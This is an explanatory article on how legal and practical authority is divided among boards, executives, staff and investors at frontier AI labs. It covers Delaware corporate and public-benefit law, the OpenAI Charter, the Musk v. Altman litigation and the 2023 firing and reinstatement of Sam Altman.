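# How authority is divided among boards, executives and staff at frontier AI labs

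## How company law divides authority

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Like other large companies, they answer to a board of directors, which holds the legal authority. Executives run the business day to day, employees do the work, and founders and investors hold the shares. These groups sometimes disagree about whether to train a larger model or release a finished one, and the people with the legal right to decide do not always get their way.

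OpenAI and Anthropic have each modified the ordinary American business corporation, and their structures are hard to understand without knowing how that corporation works. A nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of Anthropic's directors. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law governs most of the largest American companies.

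### Who holds which power

A Delaware company files a charter (formally, a certificate of incorporation) with the state. It also has bylaws, which are its internal rules on matters such as meetings and offices. Many of the powers below are defaults that a charter can change.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the management or direction of its board. A majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can make a decision, unless the charter or bylaws set a higher threshold. On a board of seven, four directors must attend, and if only four do, three votes are enough. A single director cannot veto a decision. The board can also delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, which may have only one member.

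Stockholders elect the directors but do not run the company themselves. Elections are normally held once a year, with one vote for each share, and the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director at any time without giving a reason. The main exception is a board with staggered terms, where they usually need cause. Stockholders also vote on a few fundamental matters, chiefly mergers and changes to the charter. Most charter changes require the board to propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock to then approve it. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that neither side can change the charter against the other's will.

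Stockholders cannot order a board to cancel a product. They can only replace the directors with people who will. This can be quick when a few stockholders hold enough votes. Section 228, as reproduced in Casemine's *Del. Code 8, § 228*, lets them act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, unless the charter forbids it.

Executives have only the authority that the bylaws or the board give them. *The Delaware Way*, a guide to corporate law on the state's website, describes hiring and firing executives as one of the board's basic jobs. Most employees have less authority than executives. In the United States, either side can usually end an employee's contract at any time, and company law gives employees no say in who sits on the board unless they own voting stock, which they can vote like any other shareholder.

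### What directors owe, and how far courts check

Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty forbids them from putting their own interests first. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide.

Courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a board's decision if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith. This holds even if the decision turns out to have been foolish. A breach of the duty of care generally requires gross negligence, which *The Delaware Way* describes as a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. A charter can also free directors from paying damages for such a breach, but never for disloyalty.

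For a lab, this deference cuts both ways. A board that delays a profitable model because it fears a disaster for the company is very likely safe in court, and so is a board that releases the same model after a reasonable look at the tests. The law does rule out some choices. Directors may not have the company break the law to make money, and in an ordinary company they must justify caution by what is good for the company and its stockholders. Humanity at large is not on the list. (A public benefit corporation, the form both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic use, widens it.)

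### Shares with unequal votes

Each share carries one vote by default, but a company's charter can create share classes, which are kinds of stock with their own voting and economic rights. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds shares with one vote each. Out of every 100 shares in the company, the founder's 10 carry 100 votes and the other 90 carry 90, so the founder controls about 53% of the vote.

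A charter can also give one class of shareholders the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. Anthropic relies on such a right. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the company's trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

Investors in young companies bargain for similar rights. According to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, venture capital firms buy preferred stock, which typically comes with board seats and often with a veto over certain major actions. Founders can end up with a very small stake, as at the startup NetScaler, where one venture firm came to own 60% and the founder 3%. A veto doesn't have to be in the charter. Delaware Code section 122(18) lets a company sign a contract with its stockholders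 that requires an investor's consent before the company acts, despite the board's general power to manage.

American stock exchanges call a listed business a "controlled company" when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and they exempt it from the rule that most directors must be independent. Under Delaware law, a holder with only a third of the votes can count as a controlling stockholder if that holder also has managerial authority and, in effect, the power of a majority owner. Controlling stockholder status matters mainly for deals that give the controller something other stockholders do not get. To be safe from a lawsuit, such a deal generally must be fair or be approved by directors or stockholders with no interest in it. Releasing a model would rarely count as such a deal, so these safeguards do little to restrain a controlling founder who wants to release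 one quickly.

### Nonprofits have no owners

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. It may have voting members, but many charities have none, and their directors choose their own successors. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the governing body of a nonprofit corporation can amend the charter by its own majority vote, unless the charter gives members a say.

A nonprofit has no owners who can replace a bad board, as a business does. The state attorney general provides some oversight instead, by checking that a charity's assets go to its stated purpose. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, for instance, it agreed in a memorandum with California's attorney general that its nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. An attorney general is a weaker check than an owner in one respect, having no seat on the board and learning of most decisions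 late or never.

### A right to decide and the power to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. This distinction explains much of what happens at these companies. A superior can have formal authority while a subordinate has real authority, because a superior who knows little about a proposal can always reverse it but usually has no good reason to.

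Their model has a principal (think of a board) and an agent (the executives), who look into possible projects. The board becomes informed with probability E and the executives with probability e. The board's favourite project is worth B to it, and the executives' favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average, so α measures how far their interests agree. If the board is informed, it picks its own favourite. If only the executives are informed, they recommend theirs and the board approves it. The board's expected payoff is

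E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of getting informed. The middle term is the rubber stamp. Put in some made-up numbers: if the board understands 20% of proposals and the executives understand 90%, the executives get their way 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), the board 20%, and in the remaining 8% nothing happens. The board has held all the formal authority throughout.

The imbalance also reinforces itself, because a board gains less from doing its own research when the executives are better informed and better aligned with it. Overload and urgency also lead boards to rely more on executives. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved are usually forced to approve the annual report. Company law makes this passivity fairly safe by protecting directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, although courts expect directors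 to read that information critically.

One result on communication is that a subordinate whose interests diverge enough from a superior's does better by withholding information, because an informed superior is more likely to overrule. A board would therefore hear least from its executives in the disputes where it most needs to hear from them. A director has a legal right to examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, though the records contain only what someone wrote down. If the company refuses, the director can go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper.

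In the model, executives' real authority depends partly on the directors' trust, a limit that matters for AI safety. An uninformed board approves the executives' choice because it expects to benefit from it on average. If the board stopped expecting that, it could refuse without understanding the details, because refusing takes less knowledge than choosing well.

A board depends on other people for money and labour as well as information. Another economist, Albert Hirschman, provides useful terms for this dependence. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it from within (voice). A credible threat to leave makes complaints count for more, but easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman's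 example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers who would have complained most had already switched. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps people complaining a little longer before they leave.

The ability to leave gives employees and investors power that company law does not. A board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive whom the staff support, but it cannot make the staff stay or investors fund the next round. If enough of them threaten to leave at once, the board still has the right to its decision but may be left without a working company. Fan and Nguyen recount that in November 2023, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, and that he returned within days. The threat was strong because Microsoft had promised the employees jobs, so they had much less to lose by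 resigning.

### An executive wants to release a model and a director objects

Suppose an ordinary lab has seven directors, including the chief executive, and no controlling stockholder. The chief executive plans to release a model on Friday. One director has heard that the safety tests went badly.

A chief executive may not need anyone's approval to release a model. The general corporation law does not require releases to go to the board, so the chief executive's authority depends on which decisions the board has reserved for itself and which it has delegated. If the board has not reserved release decisions, a release can go ahead while a director is still asking questions about it.

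The director can demand the test results. If the company stalls, a court can order it to produce them, but probably not by Friday. If all seven directors attend the meeting, stopping the release takes four votes, so the director needs support from three others. The chief executive is one of the seven and can block a decision by written consent, because directors acting without a meeting must all agree.

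Suppose the director finds three allies. The board can then order a halt and replace a chief executive who ignores it. A stockholder who sued over the lost profit would have to overcome the business judgment rule. The bigger risk is that the chief executive leaves and takes senior researchers along, customers go to a rival, and investors delay the next funding round. Four directors who expect this may well judge the test results to be less serious than they otherwise would.

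A board that reviews releases only afterwards will let through some that it would have refused beforehand, because a release is harder to reverse than to prevent. Aghion and Tirole analyse the case in which an agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later, but only at a loss. The principal then steps in only when it expects to lose more by letting the project continue than by reversing it. Halting a model before release causes a delay, while halting it a month afterwards means withdrawing a product that customers have built on. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the board cannot recall them.

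Stockholders who dislike the halt cannot lift it themselves. If they are scattered, replacing the directors is slow. Under the Delaware Code, only the board or someone named in the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting, which requires at least ten days' notice. But a founder with 53% of the votes can, unless the charter prevents it, remove the four directors by signing a consent, elect four others and have the model released almost on schedule. The founder could also use those votes to install directors who would stop a release that the old board had approved.

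Employees can refuse to do the work, or quit. The company can replace one engineer who does so, but it would struggle to replace the whole team that runs the model. Executives know this, which gives the team some influence before anybody resigns. A director who opposes a release but is outvoted can do little except keep arguing or resign. Resigning may embarrass the company, but the director then loses their vote and the right to see the company's records.

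## How far a public mission binds in law

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). These are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. A charity also controls OpenAI Group, and charity law is older and stricter than PBC law. Whether either company's mission constrains anyone depends largely on who can sue when directors neglect it, and very few people can.

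### What a PBC's directors must do

Delaware's law on PBCs consists of eight short sections, 361 to 368. A PBC is otherwise an ordinary corporation, so the usual rules on boards, stockholder votes and written consents still apply.

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires these companies to name at least one specific public benefit in their certificates of incorporation. It defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The benefit can be artistic, medical, religious or technological, among other things. The section sets no minimum size for the benefit, and it need not come from the company's main product.

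Under section 365, the board must run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by what the company does, and the named benefit. The statute assigns no weights to these. A board that delays a model for six months at great cost has struck a balance, and a board that considers the same risks but releases the model because the revenue will pay for safety research very probably has too.

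Directors who make such a choice have met their duties to the company and its stockholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This protection is close to the business judgment rule that protects every other Delaware board. Owning the company's stock does not in itself count as a conflict, so directors whose shares would gain from a release can vote on it.

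The statute also limits the damages a director could owe. A company can waive damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so a plaintiff would want to describe neglect of the mission as disloyalty. By default, however, section 365(c) treats a failure to balance as neither disloyalty nor bad faith for this purpose if the director has no conflict of interest. At a PBC with the usual protective clause, a board could therefore lose a lawsuit over the balancing duty and its directors would owe nothing, though a court could still order the company to change course. A company that wanted a stronger duty could write the opposite rule into its certificate of incorporation.

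A Delaware PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore both chooses the standards and judges whether the company has met them. Delaware doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have it audited by an outsider, but a company can commit itself to either in its certificate or bylaws.

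### Who can sue over the purpose

The people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue to enforce its public purpose, because Section 365(b) provides that directors owe them no duty on account of that purpose. Someone harmed by a model might sue under another law, such as product liability, but not because the board neglected its mission.

That leaves only stockholders with enough stock. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that ordinary derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, have no such minimum.

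Listing a company's shares greatly reduces the required stake. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily hold that many, and a handful of early employees could pool them. OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so the full 2% applies there. At the $500 billion at which investors valued it in October 2025, 2% was worth $10 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity, hold far more than that, but few employees could come close, even by pooling their shares with many others.

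Besides holding enough stock, the plaintiff in a derivative suit must have owned shares at the time of the decision, and must normally ask the board to act first or show why asking would be useless. Any money recovered goes to the company. A stockholder who sued to slow down a profitable product would be paying lawyers to make their own shares worth less, at least in the short run. Few stockholders would do that.

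The statute dates from 2013, and there is no known case in which a court has held a PBC's directors liable for neglecting the purpose. This doesn't prove that all directors have behaved well, because the duty is vague, the standard is forgiving and few plaintiffs are eligible to sue, so one would expect very little litigation whether or not they had. Without such a ruling, nobody can say with confidence what a judge would consider a failure to balance.

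### xAI gives up the status

A mission in a company's certificate lasts only until the company amends the certificate to remove it. Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) law originally made it harder to adopt or leave the form. When a company became a PBC, stockholders who objected could have a court appraise their shares and make the company buy them out. Leaving the form once required a two-thirds vote. Lawmakers have since removed both rules, so a PBC can now become an ordinary corporation through a normal amendment, unless its own certificate makes that harder.

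Section 363, which used to contain those rules, now contains only a ban on mergers between nonprofit corporations without stock and PBCs. OpenAI's charity therefore could not have merged into OpenAI Group.

A company can drop its benefit-corporation status with little public notice, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did. Musk formed xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended the status by May 2024, a little over two months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. Fan and Nguyen's spring 2025 study of AI startups' governance still listed xAI's stated aim, advancing the "collective understanding of the universe", among the public goals that such companies had written into their structures.

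Musk controlled xAI, so nobody inside the company was in a position to object to the change. It removed a duty that only xAI's stockholders could have enforced, and it did not require the company to stop doing anything.

### Charities answer to the attorney general

A charity has no investors, so its directors can't balance its purpose against investors' returns. The state attorney general can sue if they spend the charity's assets on other purposes. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states negotiated the 2025 restructuring agreements.

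Other people have a harder time getting into court. California's statute on charitable corporations gives the right to sue over a breach of charitable trust to the corporation, its members, officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets or a reversionary interest, which is a right to get them back. The list does not include donors as such. In the traditional view, a donor has no more stake in the money than any other citizen, unless the gift came with conditions. Courts also worry that charities would spend their time defending lawsuits from donors with strong opinions.

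In California, a charity's directors can sue to enforce its mission. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court allowed a minority of a college's trustees to sue over a plan to stop teaching osteopathy and teach conventional medicine instead. An outvoted director of a charity may therefore have a remedy that an outvoted director of a public benefit corporation lacks, although a court might apply Delaware's rules to a charity incorporated there.

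Attorneys general have broad powers but can choose whether to use them. They have small charity departments and many charities to watch, and they are politicians. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that October reached an agreement with the company instead. Someone who thinks the agreement is too soft has little recourse, because the attorney general represents the public and has already settled.

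### The OpenAI Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. Despite its name, it is not the corporate charter that a company files with the state. The statement commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

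OpenAI's Charter makes two unusual commitments. It says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. It also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

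The duty to humanity in OpenAI's Charter is legally weak, because a fiduciary duty needs someone who can enforce it and humanity as a whole can't sue. The nearest equivalent is the charity's duty to its stated purpose, which the attorney general can enforce. That duty comes from charity law and the charity's certificate of incorporation, so it would exist even if OpenAI had never published the Charter.

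OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival is weaker still. It applies if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, and OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival met that condition. A contract needs another party and reasonably definite terms, but OpenAI made this promise to nobody in particular. OpenAI is not known to have declared the condition met. If two leading labs did agree to stop competing, antitrust law might be an obstacle, since such agreements between rivals are one of the main things it forbids.

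For a time the Charter had some force through contracts. When OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. An investor would therefore have had trouble challenging the board for following the Charter, but the agreements did not require the board to follow it. PBC law would give much the same protection now. The directors of OpenAI Group could defend either helping a safer rival or declining to help as a reasonable balance.

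### The founders fall out, 2017–2018

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, made the most serious attempt to enforce its mission in court. His lawsuit grew out of an argument about control. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. According to Time (2026), they were worried that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it. Musk gave $38 million over the first few years.

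By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they needed far more money than donations would bring in, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. They could not agree on who would run it. In emails that later became public, Musk asked for clear initial control, which he said would shrink as others joined and invested. In September Musk's staff registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

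Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, replied that month that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. In the same email, he questioned why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk answered that the others could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Early in 2018, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused, and Musk left the board in February. The following year, OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary without him.

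Each side later found support in this record. OpenAI could show that Musk had been willing to have a for-profit if he controlled it. Musk's lawyers could point to Brockman's private journal entry from November 2017, which said that if the founders committed to the nonprofit and turned it into a "b-corp" three months later, the commitment would have been a lie. OpenAI responded that the lawyers had taken the passage out of context and that Brockman had been writing about Musk's demands. Both readings could be right. The founders were arguing about who should control the technology as well as whether anyone should profit from it, and PBC status did not settle who should control it.

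### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. By November the complaint contained 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others. Its central claim was that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which legally bound OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for, and that OpenAI had broken this obligation by building a giant commercial business. Musk eventually sought as much as $134 billion in damages. In April 2026 he asked for any award to go to OpenAI's charity, and for the court to remove Altman from its board.

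In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit was pending, but offered a quick trial on part of the suit. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff accepted the offer, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* that the judge postponed the antitrust claims. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a campaign to take the company down through press attacks, a pretextual demand for its records and a "sham bid" for its assets. The judge let OpenAI's harassment claims proceed as well, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

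In January 2026 the judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI sent the charitable-trust claim to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear, which is a reason to hold a trial. OpenAI had argued that Musk had no standing because the money had passed through intermediaries. She rejected this because such a rule would leave a great many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them. This was perhaps the most useful ruling in the case for donors, because it let a donor who claimed to have attached conditions to a gift reach trial while the attorney general stood aside.

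Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, and Fortune (2026) reported that two of the original 26 claims remained: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. In a linked claim, Musk accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

The three-week trial in Oakland began in late April. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI gave up its commitments to safety and open source and enriched insiders. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that the donations had come without conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). Much of the trial dealt with Altman's credibility, including testimony about the board's removal of him in 2023. The judge ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial, where the legal question was about the terms of donations made years earlier.

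On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form covered only questions about timing, so whether a trust ever existed, and whether OpenAI breached it, remain undecided. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) overstated the verdict by reporting that the jury had cleared OpenAI of breaching the trust. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the trust claim, as Local News Matters explained.

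The limitation periods were two and three years, but press accounts differ on which applied to which claim. The Ringer (2026) gives two years for the trust claim, while Michigan Public gives three. Counted back from the federal filing, the cutoffs were August 2022 and August 2021. The dispute was therefore about which event had put Musk on notice. If it was the Microsoft deal of 2023, the suit was in time. The jurors decided quickly, probably because there was evidence of notice before both cutoffs. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

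Filing deadlines are a problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission, because missions tend to erode in steps. A donor who sues at the first step will be told that little has changed and the charity is still in charge, but one who waits until the change is obvious may be told that it was obvious years ago and the suit is too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, so the deadline that defeated Musk's suit would not have stopped the state.

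The jury was only advisory. Musk was asking for remedies that judges traditionally decide, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes the law professor Shari Diamond, who explained that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. An appeals court would review the judge's own finding, and could overturn a finding of fact only for clear error. Gonzalez Rogers saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view (The Ringer) and suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026).

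Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, which has issued no known ruling. Meanwhile, the antitrust claims that the judge had set aside in 2025 came back. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, noted that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition would make them no easier to prove. On July 1 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge in Alabama, to mediate those claims and everything else without a final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Nine days later Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported an order that could lead to a hearing on the antitrust claims, though they doubted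 the claims would succeed. Antitrust law protects competition, so winning those claims would not settle any question about OpenAI's mission.

### Room to choose, and who does the choosing

Legal scholars who defend the PBC form mostly argue that it permits directors to pursue a public mission, rather than that it requires them to. They have in mind *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case about the classified-ads site Craigslist. Its two controlling stockholders ran it largely as a community service and adopted a defensive plan to stop eBay, a minority stockholder, from ever changing that. A Delaware judge struck down the plan, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy of deliberately not maximising its value for stockholders. If Craigslist had been a PBC, its directors could have argued that protecting the community service was part of their duty.

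This permission could matter a great deal for an AI lab. Directors of an ordinary company can easily justify caution to stockholders if they fear a scandal, but not if they fear a harm that would fall entirely on other people. A PBC's directors can give the harm to those people as their reason. They could also turn down a high bid because the buyer seemed reckless, whereas an ordinary board that had decided to sell control would generally have to take the best price.

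Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware's supreme court, argued in *Making It Easier for Directors to "Do the Right Thing"?* (2014) that benefit corporations were a modest but real improvement, because they put some legal power behind the idea that companies should serve more than their stockholders. But he also insisted that in American companies only stockholders have enforceable rights over managers, and that directors respond to the people who can replace them. This remains true in a public benefit corporation (PBC), where stockholders still elect the board and only they can sue it.

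Fan and Nguyen are more sceptical. They ask whether AI startups that build public goals into their structures neglect ordinary good governance, and they describe these structures as full of conflicts. They want corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. This would at least make particular directors responsible for safety, whereas the balancing duty spreads that responsibility across the whole board. But it would not change who picks the directors, so a controlling founder could still fill the committee with like-minded people.

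The sceptics seem to be right about the statute alone. The permission it gives directors is valuable, but only to the extent that they wish to use it. This is presumably why neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on the PBC form by itself. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI Group has the charity above it. The restructuring agreements also remove safety and security questions from the balancing test by requiring OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding them.

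Suppose the seven directors in the earlier example, with a model due out on Friday, sit on the board of a PBC. Four of them vote to halt the release because the tests suggest a danger to the public. They have no conflict of interest and have read the results, so a stockholder who sues over the lost profit will almost certainly lose. The next week, whoever appoints the directors replaces those four. The new majority reads the same results, decides that the benefits to users and stockholders outweigh the danger, and releases the model. A stockholder with 2% of the shares who sues over the neglected mission will very probably lose too.

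## The firing and return of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The directors had the legal right to fire him, and no court or regulator ordered them to reverse the decision. By late Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

### From Friday to Tuesday

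At the time, the nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI through a board of six. Greg Brockman, the company's president, chaired the board, and Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were also members. The other three directors worked elsewhere and owned no OpenAI equity. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

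Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 to fire Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that they signed the termination on November 16. They told Altman at noon the next day and immediately published a statement that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving an example (OpenAI, 2023). The directors also removed Brockman from the board and expected him to stay on as president, but he quit within hours.

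The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive with less than a day's notice. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed.

Over the weekend the board talked to Altman about coming back, while Microsoft prepared for the talks to fail. By Saturday night Microsoft's lawyers had the paperwork ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., where he could work. Murati used her new position to rehire Altman, according to text messages described by Field. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that the company was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

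On Monday OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then stepped down. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and they named two people they wanted as directors, including Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. Published counts of the signatures differ because employees kept signing throughout the day. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, leaving three directors who had not.

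The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Taylor as chairman and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

Microsoft had no vote on the new directors, but Altman texted its executives about candidates. Nadella rejected one with "No", and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another a "strong strong no". GeekWire likens this to a "shadow veto", which may be a little too strong. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, worried that Summers was too "mercurial", but Summers still got the seat. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial in Musk v. Altman that Microsoft had suggested 14 people, only one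 of whom ever joined the board, and not until later.

### The directors' case against Altman

The directors did not publish their evidence at the time. Much of it came out through Musk's lawsuit.

Toner testified that the firing had no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them. Both women learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was only a research preview built on existing technology.

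These complaints are about the trust that an uninformed board relies on in Aghion and Tirole's model. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed". Part-time directors can accept that while they believe what the chief executive tells them, but these directors no longer believed Altman.

Their most detailed evidence was a 52-page memo by Sutskever, who testified about it under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors had asked for the memo, in which Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several directors left and most of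 those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The memo was long but weakly supported. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also repeated claims she had passed on from other people, including one about why Altman had left the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He did not check these claims with the people concerned, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. One section dealt with an internal safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, but when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He did not withdraw the accusations, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the board's process rushed and attributed this to inexperience.

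The accusations may still have been true. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had complained to him in writing about constant panic and shifting priorities in September 2022, more than a year before the firing. But she described her concerns as "completely management related", a milder criticism than the case the directors built partly on her material. Altman testified that he was an honest businessperson.

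Sutskever also described an attempt that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more open to the idea than he was. He did not know which side had made the first approach. He said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles, which he could not name. This is the recollection of one participant, who opposed the merger. A merger would have given the board a management team willing to run OpenAI without Altman, which it badly needed by then.

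### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work.

According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the investigators who reviewed the firing concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI.

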